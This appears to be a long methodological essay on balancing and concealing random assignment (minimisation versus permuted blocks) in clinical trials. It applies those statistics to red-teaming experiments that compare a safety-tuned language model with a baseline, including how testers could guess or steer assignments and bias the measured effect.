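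In the eye-disease trial, a re-randomisation test with 10,000 replays gave *p*-values of 0.013, 0.027 and 0.117, close to the standard test's 0.016, 0.032 and 0.129. Coart and colleagues also drew 500 smaller trials from the same data. The two tests' *p*-values usually differed by less than 0.01 with 400 patients and less than 0.02 with 100. This agreement is reassuring, but the minimisation factors barely predicted the outcome in that trial. In red-teaming, harm category or language may predict the outcome strongly, so a re-randomisation test could differ more from an unadjusted one.

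The test has fewer possible sequences to compare at *p* = 1, because only ties involve chance. If a run contains five ties, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences. They come in mirror-image pairs with equal and opposite differences, so a two-sided *p*-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.06. Balancing directly on a continuous risk score usually leaves no ties after the first unit. Only two sequences are then possible, the real one and its mirror image, and the *p*-value is always 1. Ties are more common with a few categorical factors. Atkinson's simulations with four two-level factors imply that about 15% of assignments were ties, which would give about 18 ties in 120 conversations, enough for a test. Including a random element in every assignment removes the problem.

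The replay is also less reliable for testing whether a difference stays within a margin, such as whether the tuned model answers harmless questions at most 3 points less often than the baseline. Kojima (2026), in *Fast Power Evaluation under Biased-Coin Minimization*, explains that for yes-or-no outcomes the test is exact when the hypothesis is no effect on any unit, but not when it is a margin like this, because a single yes-or-no answer cannot change by 3 points. With such a margin, the test may reject too often or too rarely if the tuning's effect varies between strata. Kojima offers a formula-based test of the average effect that estimates the variance from simulated assignments and avoids this error in large samples.

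### Several conversations from one tester

In the example with 12 testers who hold ten conversations each, suppose that differences between testers account for a tenth of the variance in outcomes.

If each tester works with only one model, the true variance of the comparison is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times what a formula for 120 independent conversations gives. An analysis that ignores testers would then produce false positives about 16% of the time. If every tester has five conversations with each model, stable differences in skill between testers cancel out, and the true variance is 0.9 times what the formula gives. Ignoring testers then makes the test slightly too conservative, with about 4% false positives. Kahan and Morris likewise explain that assigning whole clusters creates correlation within the arms, whereas balancing creates correlation between them.

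Coart and colleagues advise against stratifying the analysis by hospital unless hospitals differ strongly and are few. Testers often meet both conditions. Experts may be much more skilled than novices, and twelve testers add only 11 terms to the statistical model. With dozens of testers who hold two or three conversations each, a *random effect*, which estimates how much testers vary instead of fitting a separate term for each, needs less data.

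A re-randomisation test must repeat the assignment the way it was originally done. If the program assigned whole testers, the test should reassign all of a tester's conversations together. If it assigned conversations one by one with tester identity as a factor, the test should reassign them one by one with the same factor.

Neither balance nor adjustment deals with differences in how much the tuning affects each tester's success. If the tuning stops novices but not experts, the average effect depends on who took part. More conversations with the same 12 people would give a more precise estimate of the effect for them, but a developer who wants to know how well the model would resist other attackers needs more testers.

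## How well can the next assignment be predicted?

Anyone who knows the minimisation rule and its factors, the new session's level on each factor, and the running counts of earlier sessions in each arm can work out the preferred arm before submitting the session. In the example with 24 earlier sessions, a new tester who writes in English would get sums of 18 for the tuned model and 17 for the baseline for a fraud session, and so expect the baseline. For a self-harm session the sums are 17 and 18, so the tester would expect the tuned model. A tester who is free to choose the harm category can therefore choose the model, whereas a doctor cannot change a patient's age to get a particular treatment. The tester gets the chosen model every time if *p* is 1, and four times in five if *p* is 0.8.

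Minimisation determines each assignment only when the session arrives, so the developer has no list to hide and must instead keep testers from learning the earlier assignments.

The *correct-guess rate*, *g*, is the share of assignments that a guesser gets right. If a fair coin toss assigns each unit to one of two arms, *g* is 0.5 on average, whatever the guesser knows.

### A guesser who knows everything

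McPherson, Campbell and Elbourne (2013), in *Investigating the relationship between predictability and imbalance in minimisation*, ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of trial size, number of factors and *p*. Their guesser knows the algorithm, the factors and arm of every earlier patient, and the factors of the next one. They called an assignment predictable if the counts favoured one arm and the patient went to that arm. Ties never counted as predictable, although a guesser gets half of them right by luck. So

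*g* = predictable share + ½ × share of ties.

With two factors of two levels each and *p* = 1, the counts settled 72% of assignments and the other 28% were ties, which gives *g* = 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. With *p* = 0.7, the predictable share was 60%. Those are the 70% of untied assignments that followed the preference, so 0.60/0.7 = 86% of assignments were untied, 14% were ties, and *g* = 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67. The same conversion for the other two-arm simulations with two-level factors gives:

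| Factors | Predictable, *p* = 1 | *g*, *p* = 1 | Predictable, *p* = 0.7 | *g*, *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 49–50% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.86 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.90 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.93 | 65% | 0.69 |

Adding factors makes the assignment easier to guess because ties become rarer. A guesser is right with probability *p* when there is no tie and half the time when there is one, so in the long run *g* cannot exceed *p*, however many factors the developer adds.

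McPherson and colleagues saw no real benefit in lowering *p* when there is only one factor, since the predictable share hardly changes. They suggested using blocks instead, or keeping *p* at 1 and making prediction harder in some other way, such as concealing the factors from the people who recruit patients. But lowering *p* has a benefit that their measure doesn't capture. With one factor, every assignment either widens or narrows the gap between the arms at the new unit's level. Minimisation keeps that gap small, so the two kinds of assignment must occur about equally often. The predictable assignments are the ones that narrow the gap, so they make up about half the total at any *p* above 0.5.

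The other half changes with *p*. At *p* = 1 it consists entirely of ties, and the guesser gets half of those right. At *p* = 0.7, ties make up 29% of all assignments, and another 21% go against the preference, so the guesser gets them wrong. For one factor, the guesser's overall success rate is *g* = 1 − 1/(4*p*), which falls from 0.75 at *p* = 1 to 0.64 at *p* = 0.7. A lower *p* also leaves no assignment certain, whereas at *p* = 1 the guesser knows which ones are and could save the best jailbreak for one of them.

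The number of levels made little difference to predictability. With two factors of four levels each, the predictable share at *p* = 1 was 70% instead of 72%, and making some levels rarer than others barely changed it. Adding arms reduced predictability more. With two factors, the share fell to 56% for three arms and 45% for four, so assignments are harder to predict when a developer tests two tuned versions against the baseline than when they test only one.

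Assignments are hardest to keep unpredictable in small experiments, because a low *p* reduces balance more in them. McPherson and colleagues recommended *p* = 0.9 for 100 patients and four factors with evenly filled levels, and *g* is still about 0.85 at that value.

### How stratified blocks compare

Blocks also give assignments away. In blocks of four, as explained earlier, someone who remembers every assignment in a stratum can be certain of one in three. The same person can often guess the second assignment in a block too. If the first goes to the tuned model, the block has two baseline places left and one tuned place, so a guess of baseline is right two times in three. The third assignment is certain in a third of blocks and a coin toss in the rest, so the guesser gets it right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time. Over a complete block,

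*g* = (1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/4 = 0.71.

Unfinished blocks lower both *g* and the share of assignments that can be predicted with certainty, because the easiest guesses come at the end of a block. If the developer's 120 conversations fall at random into 48 equally likely strata, *g* is about 0.63 and only one assignment in six is certain. Minimisation with three factors and *p* = 0.8 would give a *g* of about 0.76, judging by McPherson and colleagues' simulations. With 400 prompts in 1,200 strata, *g* for blocks is only 0.53, but the blocks barely balance anything.

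Coart and colleagues measured *g* for two guessers in their ovarian cancer simulations, with blocks of four and with minimisation at *p* = 0.9. One guesser saw only the total number of patients in each arm and always guessed the smaller arm. The other knew the algorithm and the full history.

| Factors | Blocks, totals known | Minimisation, totals known | Blocks, everything known | Minimisation, everything known |
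|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

With one factor, the results for a guesser who knows everything match the values derived above. With more factors, the next assignment becomes harder to guess under blocking, because each stratum holds fewer assignments, but easier to guess under minimisation.

The columns for known totals matter more in practice because investigators can easily learn the totals. A project dashboard that shows how many conversations each model has had would raise *g* to 0.65 under minimisation. Coart and colleagues call the predictability unacceptably high even when investigators know only these counts, and want to withhold both the counts and the details of the algorithm from them.

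Chen and Lee (2011), in *Two-Way Minimization*, tried to make minimisation harder to predict. Their method randomly chooses, for each new person, whether to balance the arms' total numbers or their mix of factors. They simulated 10,000 trials of 20 or 40 people for each setting and tested two ways of guessing the next assignment, which were to pick the opposite arm from the last one or to pick the smaller arm. These guesses were right about 70% of the time under deterministic minimisation and unstratified blocks of four. Minimisation with *p* = 0.7 was somewhat less predictable, but still too predictable for Chen and Lee. Two-way minimisation and stratified blocks both lowered the rate to about 55%.

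Those last figures are too favourable, because neither guesser uses the factors. With three two-level factors, 40 people fall into eight strata of about five each, and someone who tracked each stratum's blocks separately would be right about two-thirds of the time. Two-way minimisation has a similar weakness, because when balancing the totals and balancing the factors both favour the same arm, the assignment is certain and anyone with the counts can predict it.

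### Guessers who see only their own site

A doctor in a medical trial usually sees only the patients at one hospital, but patients at the other hospitals also affect the next assignment. Brown, Thorpe and Hawkins (2005), in *Minimisation-reducing predictability for multicentre trials*, used data from real trials to study how well someone with this limited knowledge could guess the next assignment. At the time, European regulators strongly discouraged methods such as minimisation.

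They simulated the assignments in six trials more than 1,000 times. Their guessers used three simple rules: guess the opposite arm from the hospital's last patient, guess the arm with fewer patients at that hospital so far, or guess the arm with fewer of the hospital's last five patients. In a 2006 presentation of the study, Brown attributed these methods to Hills. Hills had found that assignments were highly predictable when the clinician was a factor and much less so otherwise, and therefore recommended leaving the clinician out.

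With the hospital as a factor and *p* = 1, the average correct-guess rate reached 65% in the worst case. It fell to 60% at *p* = 0.9, about 56% at *p* = 0.8 and 52% at *p* = 0.7. Leaving the hospital out lowered the rate by up to 9 percentage points, about as much as setting *p* to 0.8 did, but it allowed differences of up to 36 patients between the arms at one hospital. Brown and colleagues therefore disagreed with Hills and would keep the hospital as a factor, with *p* set to 0.8.

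A developer who balances on tester identity faces the same choice, with testers in place of hospitals. Each of 12 testers would see about a twelfth of the past assignments, so Brown's figures are a better guide than McPherson's to how well testers could guess the next one. They are still only a rough guide, because a tester who also knows the rule and the other factors can guess more accurately than the three simple strategies allow.

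Brown's presentation also shows that guessers can achieve high success rates by luck. The highest rates in the six trials were roughly 66% to 75% at *p* = 0.8, and coin tosses produced almost the same range, 64% to 75%. Brown advised that each hospital should recruit more than 15 patients, to make very high rates less likely. Similarly, a tester with ten conversations has a 17% chance of guessing at least seven models correctly by luck alone. A developer who asks testers to guess should pool their answers before concluding that anyone can predict the assignments.

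It is harder to establish whether people try to predict the next assignment. Brown and colleagues asked 25 clinicians and research nurses, and 21 said they did not. Some of the 21 thought it unethical or knew it would cause bias, and others had not realised it was possible. The other four kept a log of earlier allocations, which is all that the three guessing rules require. These four are the source of the later claim in the literature that 16% of investigators try to predict. The sample is tiny, and some people may not have wanted to admit to predicting.

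Trial statisticians have become more worried about prediction. In the British survey *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, the share of minimisation users who were unconcerned that the method is largely deterministic fell from 28% in 2003 to zero by 2011. Some respondents left the minimisation factors out of the trial protocol, so that a doctor with a complete log would still not know the whole rule.

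### Kahan and colleagues against Berger

Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, prefer simple randomisation, because earlier assignments then don't help anyone predict the next one. If researchers want arms of equal size, Kahan and colleagues recommend balancing across the whole trial rather than within each site, because recruiters know their own site's past assignments best. If researchers must balance within sites, Kahan and colleagues recommend minimisation with a random element rather than permuted blocks, with site as one factor among others. The next assignment then depends partly on patients the local recruiter has never seen.

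Published trials fell far short of this advice. Kahan and colleagues examined 152 trials without full blinding that four leading medical journals published in 2010. Only four reported simple randomisation. Sixty-seven balanced within sites, and 39 of those used permuted blocks. Only six of the 39 reported varying the block size at random. Of the 13 that used minimisation within sites, 12 did not report whether the rule had a random element. In 149 trials, readers could not tell whether the recruiters knew the earlier allocations.

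Berger (2016) agreed with most of their article in a reply, *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials*, but repeated the 2005 argument that predictable assignments are only partly concealed.

Berger also rejected simple randomisation. By chance it can put many early patients in one arm and many late ones in the other, and any change over the course of the trial then distorts the comparison. The same could happen in a red-teaming study if testers improve week by week. Berger added that no researcher would accept a sequence that sent everyone to one arm. They would draw another, so the method they actually use is not simple randomisation, and nobody has specified which sequences it excludes. Berger preferred methods that set a limit on how far the arms may differ in size and leave assignments as random as possible within it. (In a trial with a few hundred patients, a sequence with only one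 arm is too unlikely to matter. Drift over time is the better argument.)

Both sides reject permuted blocks within sites. Berger's reply does not discuss minimisation, so it does not address Kahan and colleagues' preference for it over blocks. The simulations support that preference when recruiters see only their own site. If each site has its own blocks of four, a recruiter who keeps a log guesses the next assignment correctly 71% of the time over complete blocks, compared with at most 65% on average in Brown and colleagues' trials with deterministic minimisation and 56% with *p* = 0.8. But minimisation is easier to predict than blocks for someone who sees the whole history. With five factors, Coart and colleagues found a *g* of 0.67 for blocks and 0.86 for minimisation. A developer therefore has to know what the testers can see before choosing between the two.

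### Who could guess in an AI evaluation?

A script that works through a frozen file of prompts does not act on predictions of the next assignment. However, the developer should freeze the order before choosing the random seed. Otherwise someone could run the assignment program in advance, look at the result and rearrange the file.

Human testers choose their prompts, and they can often tell which model they have just used. Kahan and colleagues warn that side effects in one arm can unblind a trial, and Berger gives the example of reactions at the injection site, which can reveal the treatment immediately. A refusal can likewise reveal the model. Suppose the tuned model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the baseline refuses 50%, with each refusal independent of the others. A tester sends five requests in a conversation and guesses that the model is the tuned one if it refuses at least four.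 The guess is right 92% of the time for the tuned model and 81% of the time for the baseline, or 87% overall. Refusals within a real conversation are probably correlated, so the tester would guess somewhat less accurately than this.

A tester who sometimes misidentifies the model can still use a log of past assignments to help predict the next one. In blocks of two, a tester who knew the first assignment for certain would always know the second, giving a *g* of 0.75. A tester who recognises the first model 87% of the time reaches 0.68.

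Testers may be able to tell which model wrote an answer even when model names are removed and neither model refuses. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare unlabelled answers from four AI systems. They displayed all the answers in the same format and based the main analysis on answers without citations, because the choice of sources and the citation style might let physicians infer which system had written an answer. This precaution does not show how often the physicians could have done so. Feng and colleagues also worried that regular users of OpenEvidence, one of the four systems, might be used to its answers. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an account, which could mean that account holders recognised its answers or that they preferred a familiar style.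 Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, found that anonymous answers of the kind shown on a public leaderboard can reveal their source model, even among models of the same family.

How much of the history a tester can collect depends on how the evaluation is organised. Twelve contractors who work separately are in much the same position as doctors at twelve hospitals. If they discuss their sessions in a shared channel, they can together assemble most of the history. In a study with only one or two testers, each sees much or all of it. In a company that tests its own model, the engineers who wrote the assignment program may also write some of the attacks. These engineers know the rule, the factors and perhaps the running counts, so they come closest to the guesser in McPherson and colleagues' simulations.

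Automated testers differ just as much in how well they can predict the next assignment. If the developer wipes a tester's memory after every conversation and gives it no access to the records, it has nothing to base a guess on. A tester that keeps its memory has a perfect log of its own conversations, which covers the whole experiment if it is the only tester. It can also easily do the sums for every possible next session, which few people would bother to do by hand. An agent with access to the project's files might also find the allocation rule there.

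An automated tester's prompts can also depend on the coming assignment without the tester trying to predict it. Suppose the tester sends a stronger attack whenever the previous conversation ended in a refusal. A refusal makes it more likely that the previous conversation was with the tuned model, and a rule that balances the arms then tends to assign the next one to the baseline. The baseline would receive more than its share of the strong attacks, although nothing in the attack program refers to either model. If a coin toss decided every assignment, the strong attacks would be equally likely to go to either model.

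## How does a predictable assignment bias the result?

Correctly guessing the next assignment biases the result only if the tester can also choose what to send or when to send it. That choice also has to depend on something that affects the outcome and that the assignment rule doesn't balance and the analysis doesn't adjust for.

A predictable assignment makes the arms less comparable only if testers can guess the next arm, can choose which prompt to send, and choose by something that the rule does not balance. With a fair coin, testers can guess no better than chance, and with a frozen file of prompts, they have no choice to make. If the rule balances language, a tester who sends English prompts whenever the baseline seems due has little effect, because minimisation keeps the numbers of English prompts in the two arms close.

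Berger and Christophi (2003), in *Randomization Technique, Allocation Concealment, Masking, And Susceptibility Of Trials To Selection Bias*, describe how predictable assignments can bias a medical trial that uses minimisation. An investigator who has examined a patient can work out the assignment, then decide whether to enrol that patient based on a characteristic that the minimisation rule ignores. For a red-teaming tester, the obvious characteristic to use is how good the jailbreak is.

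In another of their examples, the investigator chooses an acceptable range for each patient's probability of receiving the active treatment, and waits to enrol the patient until the current probability is in that range. A tester could likewise hold back an exceptional jailbreak until the probability of assignment to a particular model suited them.

### How large the error can be

*A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) describes a classic way to measure the danger of predictable assignments, which Blackwell and Hodges introduced in 1957. An investigator who knows all the past assignments guesses each new one. The *expected bias factor* is the expected number of correct guesses minus *n*/2, the average number correct if coin tosses made the *n* assignments. If *g* is the correct-guess rate, the factor equals *n*(*g* − ½). With 120 conversations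 and *g* = 0.86, a tester makes about 43 more correct guesses than expected by chance.

How much this distorts the harmful-response rate depends on how the tester uses the guesses. Suppose a tester has equal numbers of hard prompts, which draw a harmful response 30% of the time, and easy prompts, which draw one 10% of the time. Suppose also that the tuning has no effect, so these rates apply to both models. The tester wants the tuning to look good, so they send a hard prompt when they expect the baseline and an easy one when they expect the tuned model.

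If the guesses are equally accurate for both models, a share *g* of the baseline's prompts are hard, but only 1 − *g* of the tuned model's. The expected harmful-response rates, in per cent, are

baseline: 30*g* + 10(1 − *g*) = 10 + 20*g*

tuned model: 30(1 − *g*) + 10*g* = 30 − 20*g*

The false difference is therefore (2*g* − 1) × 20 percentage points. At *g* = 0.86, the baseline's rate is 27% and the tuned model's is 13%, so tuning that has no effect appears to have halved the rate of harmful responses. With *p* = 0.7, *g* cannot exceed 0.7, so the false difference is at most 8 points. The false difference is zero when *g* = 0.5.

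The next table applies the formula to correct-guess rates from the simulations described earlier. The last two columns give the chance that an unadjusted test finds a significant difference between the models, which should be 5%.

| Assignment and guesser | *g* | False difference | Significant, 120 conversations | Significant, 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0 points | 5% | 5% |
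| Minimisation, *p* = 0.8, guesser sees own site only | 0.56 | 2.4 | 6% | 9% |
| Minimisation, *p* = 0.7, guesser knows everything | 0.67 | 6.8 | 15% | 40% |
| Minimisation, *p* = 1, guesser knows everything | 0.86 | 14.4 | 52% | 96% |

A larger experiment is more likely to give the wrong answer, because the standard error shrinks and the false difference does not. A low *p*-value may rule out chance without ruling out bias, as Berger and Christophi point out. Zhang's *Efficient Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Smallest Selection Bias in Clinical Trials* proves that the advantage of guessing persists in large trials under both Pocock and Simon's rule and stratified blocks.

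A re-randomisation test doesn't help either, because it keeps the prompts fixed, and this tester would have sent different ones if the earlier assignments had been different. The test usually protects against false positives, but Berger and colleagues name this kind of dependence as the exception.

The false difference is smaller if few testers exploit their guesses. If only one of the 12 testers does so, with *g* = 0.86, it falls to a twelfth of 14.4, or 1.2 points. That tester's bias may still be detectable. Berger and Christophi recommend plotting outcomes within each arm against the probability, just before assignment, of getting the active treatment. In the example with *p* = 0.7, prompts that reached the baseline as expected would succeed 30% of the time, and those that reached it against expectation only 10%, although the model is the same.

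Even a weak preference can matter in a small trial. *Assessing allocation bias in stratified clinical trials with multi-component endpoints* (Schoenen, Heussen and Hilgers, 2026) simulated trials with 16 to 64 patients. The simulated investigator enrolled a patient likely to do well when the treatment arm had fewer patients, one likely to do badly when the control arm had fewer, and an average one when the arms were equal in size. The false positive rate rose above 5% when this selection shifted patients' expected results by only 5% or 10% of the effect that the trial could detect with 80% power.

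In Schoenen and colleagues' simulations, blocks of four caused the largest increase. A coin that favoured the smaller arm of the stratum two times in three was among the least affected methods. Schoenen and colleagues did not discuss minimisation, but minimisation with a single factor and *p* = 2/3 is the same procedure as this coin. The tester in the example has a much stronger influence than the investigator in their simulations. By choosing a hard or an easy prompt, the tester moves the chance of success 10 percentage points above or below the average of 20%. This shift is about half the difference that 120 conversations can detect with 80% power.

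### A tester who wants to break the tuned model

If the developer pays testers a bonus for every harmful response from the tuned model, testers have a reason to send their hard prompts when they expect that model. This can hide a real benefit of the safety tuning.

Suppose the tuning halves the success rates, from 30% to 15% for hard prompts and from 10% to 5% for easy ones. With equal numbers of each in both arms, the baseline's rate would be 20% and the tuned model's 10%. But at *g* = 0.86, the tuned model gets mostly hard prompts and the baseline mostly easy ones. Their rates are then 13.6% and 12.8%, so the tuning appears to have made the model slightly worse. At *g* = 0.67, the tuned model's rate is 11.7% and the baseline's is 16.6%, which shows about half of the benefit.

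*The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* represents both motives with one number, which is positive if the investigator prefers patients likely to do well and negative if the investigator prefers those likely to do badly. A developer cannot assume that the testers' biases will cancel out. Employees who worked on the tuning may all share a bias in one direction, and contractors on a bonus scheme may all share the opposite bias.

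### Steering the assignment with the prompt

Testers who write their own prompts can choose the model without waiting, by changing the prompt's language as well as its harm category. In the earlier table of 24 sessions, a new tester's self-harm prompt in English has sums of 17 for the tuned model and 18 for the baseline, so it goes to the tuned model if *p* is 1. Translating the prompt into another language changes the sums to 13 and 12, so it goes to the baseline instead.

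An experienced tester could do the same with a cyber prompt, for which the sums are identical. If testers also choose the harm category, each has eight combinations of category and language. Seven of these assign a new tester to the baseline and one to the tuned model. These numbers are reversed for an experienced tester, so both kinds of tester can reach either model.

Steering can cause a larger error than guessing because the tester can avoid combinations that would produce a tie, which raises the correct-guess rate to *p*. In the example with hard and easy prompts, the false difference could reach the full 20 points at *p* = 1 and 12 points at *p* = 0.8.

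Testers can also steer the assignment under stratified blocks, if they know of a stratum whose current block has only baseline places left. Coin tosses prevent this. Under any method, the developer can prevent most steering by setting each session's category and language before the tester starts writing. Labelling the finished prompts with a classifier is less secure, because jailbreakers are skilled at disguising one kind of request as another.

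Someone with access to the records can also steer later assignments by relabelling earlier sessions. For the new tester's English self-harm prompt, the sums are 17 for the tuned model and 18 for the baseline, so the tuned model is preferred. If someone relabels one past baseline session from self-harm to fraud, the sums tie at 17. Relabelling a second lowers the baseline's sum to 16, so the baseline is preferred. Both corrections might be accurate, but the person could still have timed them to change the assignment.

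Honest relabelling can have a similar effect if reviewers have read the answers, because they correct fewer labels after reading refusals. Suppose they move six of the baseline's sessions into the cyber category but only two of the tuned model's. The baseline then has four extra cyber sessions on record, so the rule will tend to send later cyber sessions to the tuned model. Keeping the original labels for balancing, as Coart and colleagues advise, prevents both problems. Berger and Christophi also recommend that every trial report list its stratification errors or state that there were none.

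### Subversion in clinical trials

People have interfered with assignments in real trials, though in the best-documented cases they exploited poor concealment rather than calculating the next assignment. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hernia surgery trial from the mid-1990s. The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, so surgeons might consider it less suitable for older and frailer patients. For the first 327 patients, clinicians opened numbered, sealed envelopes to learn which operation to perform.

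The median age in this period was 59 in the experimental group and 63 in the control group. The problem came from three clinicians. Their patients' median ages in the experimental and control groups were 57 and 72 for the first clinician, 47 and 72 for the second, and 33 and 69 for the third. The third clinician had 13 patients in each group, so comparing group sizes would not have revealed the problem. According to one surgeon's records, some envelopes had gone unused and others were out of order. The researchers left the three clinicians' patients out of the final analysis.

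The trial then moved to a central telephone service that used minimisation, and the age differences disappeared. This is weak evidence that clinicians stopped selecting patients, because age was one of the factors in the minimisation and the groups would have stayed similar in age even if the selection had continued. Kennedy and colleagues also mention another trial in which people subverted a central telephone service, probably because its sequence of blocks was predictable. That case is closer to the danger with minimisation, which is that people can predict the next assignment.

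*Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (Schulz, 1995) reports anonymous accounts collected at more than 20 workshops for junior doctors. At each workshop, over half of the 20 to 25 participants described at least one case in which they or someone else had deciphered an assignment sequence. Many had worked on several trials, so this does not mean that sequences were deciphered in half of all trials. Most accounts described simple methods, such as reading a sequence posted on a bulletin board. One participant found a senior doctor searching the chief investigator's office for the sequence and joined the search.

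Some people interfered with the assignment for reasons other than changing the result. One doctor wanted more practice at a particular kind of hysterectomy. In another trial, a pharmacy ran out of one drug over a weekend and gave everyone the other to avoid slowing enrolment. Similarly, a technician in a model evaluation might send all sessions to the baseline while the tuned model's server is down. If the testers on duty that day are unusually skilled, this biases the comparison even though nobody meant to influence it.

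Selection should produce differences between the groups at the start of a trial. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (Chalmers, Celano and colleagues, 1983) looked for such differences in 145 papers on treating heart attacks. At least one characteristic that affects survival differed significantly between the groups in 14% of trials with concealed randomisation, 27% of those whose randomisation may not have been concealed, and 58% of those without randomised controls.

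### How much poor concealment exaggerates effects

*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) gives the best-known estimate of the effect on results, based on 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth. Compared with trials that had adequate allocation concealment, odds ratios were exaggerated by 41% in trials with inadequate concealment and by 30% in trials that did not describe it clearly.

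Later evidence points to a much smaller average effect. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, pooled studies that compare trials with and without particular flaws. For inadequate concealment, they report a ratio of odds ratios (the odds ratio in flawed trials divided by that in sound ones) of 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 0.97. The 41% in the 1995 study corresponds to a ratio of 0.59.

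If the baseline has a harmful-response rate of 20% and tuning has no effect, an odds ratio of 0.59 would make the tuned model's rate appear to be 13%, a false improvement of 7 percentage points. An odds ratio of 0.92 would make it appear to be 18.7%, a false improvement of 1.3 points.

In some fields there is no sign of exaggeration. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* compared trials within 46 meta-analyses with yes-or-no outcomes and found an average ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.04. These averages include many trials in which nobody interfered, so they reveal little about the size of the bias when someone does. In the hernia trial, the difference in median age was 4 years overall but between 15 and 36 years for the three clinicians.

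Some of the exaggeration may come from biased assessment rather than selection. The review *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates* found that 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes linked poor or unclear concealment to significantly larger effects, as did 5 of 6 studies of subjective outcomes. Enrolling healthier patients in one group should affect death rates as well as subjective ratings, so the stronger link for subjective outcomes suggests that biased assessment also plays a part.

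Wang, Parpia and colleagues found a ratio of 0.69 for subjective outcomes when the assessors were not blind, a larger distortion than poor concealment caused. A ratio of that size would produce a false improvement of about 5 points in the example above. Whether a response is harmful is often subjective, so a developer who conceals assignments carefully but lets raters see the model's name has probably left the larger source of bias in place.

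### Selection under a fair coin

Selection can distort a result even when nobody can predict the next assignment. A clear example in AI research comes from two trials in which METR, an evaluation group, assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), sixteen developers listed real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only after the forecasts were made, the researchers flipped a simulated fair coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

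In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second study with newer tools and the same kind of assignment. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and METR paid them $50 an hour. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." METR thinks this happened mainly because developers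 expected more from AI than before, though the lower pay probably contributed.

Developers kept some tasks out of the study because a 50% chance of having to work without AI was enough to deter them, even though they could not tell which assignment a task would get. Concealment could not have prevented this, since developers already submitted each task before learning its assignment. Randomisation still divided the submitted tasks fairly, so the study could measure how much AI helped with those. But the tasks that AI would have helped with most were more likely to be missing from both arms.

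There is a little evidence for this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced the time by 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. The 20% figure is only a rough illustration, because nobody has data on the missing tasks and TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect.

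Red-teamers might similarly hold back their best jailbreaks because a coin toss could waste them on the tuned model. Suppose 30% of the testers' jailbreaks are new and valuable, and these succeed 60% of the time on the baseline and 10% on the tuned model. The rest succeed 20% of the time on the baseline and 15% on the tuned model. Over all the jailbreaks, the tuning lowers the harmful-response rate from 32% to 13.5%, an improvement of 18.5 points. If testers hold back the valuable ones, the measured improvement will be only 5 points. Minimisation would not change this, because it can balance only the prompts that testers submit.

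METR also found selection after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This selection makes the arms differ, because if people abandon the slowest tasks in one arm, its average time will be too short. Similarly, a tester who recognises the tuned model from its first refusal may give up and start a new session. The model's developer should therefore count every conversation from the moment of assignment, including abandoned ones.

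METR is considering several changes to the design. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade developers to submit all their tasks. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task would make them less selective about tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR could also give developers fixed tasks. In red-teaming, this would mean giving testers a set of goals or jailbreaks, which stops them from choosing their own but excludes attacks that only they would have thought of.

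## How can the groups be balanced without making assignment predictable?

Fixing the prompts before assignment is also the strongest protection against predictable assignments. The developer collects all the prompts, or the opening prompt and goal of each live conversation, labels them with the factors and locks the file before anyone draws an assignment. Guessing the assignments then doesn't help testers, because they have nothing left to choose. The drawback is that a jailbreak a tester thinks of halfway through the study has to wait, though weekly batches shorten the wait. The developer should balance each batch on its own, because a rule that made up for last week's imbalances would help testers guess this week's assignments while they were still writing prompts.

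If testers must choose prompts as they go, a central server should record each prompt and its factors and lock the entry before connecting the tester to a model. *Impact of a pharmacist-led implant education service on patient knowledge* (Tortolano, Oubaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. A pharmacist had to enter and validate every minimisation factor before the system revealed the patient's group, and nobody could change the assignment by hand. Such a system requires some software and adds a short delay. It stops a tester from swapping the prompt after seeing the model, but not from guessing the assignment before submitting the entry.

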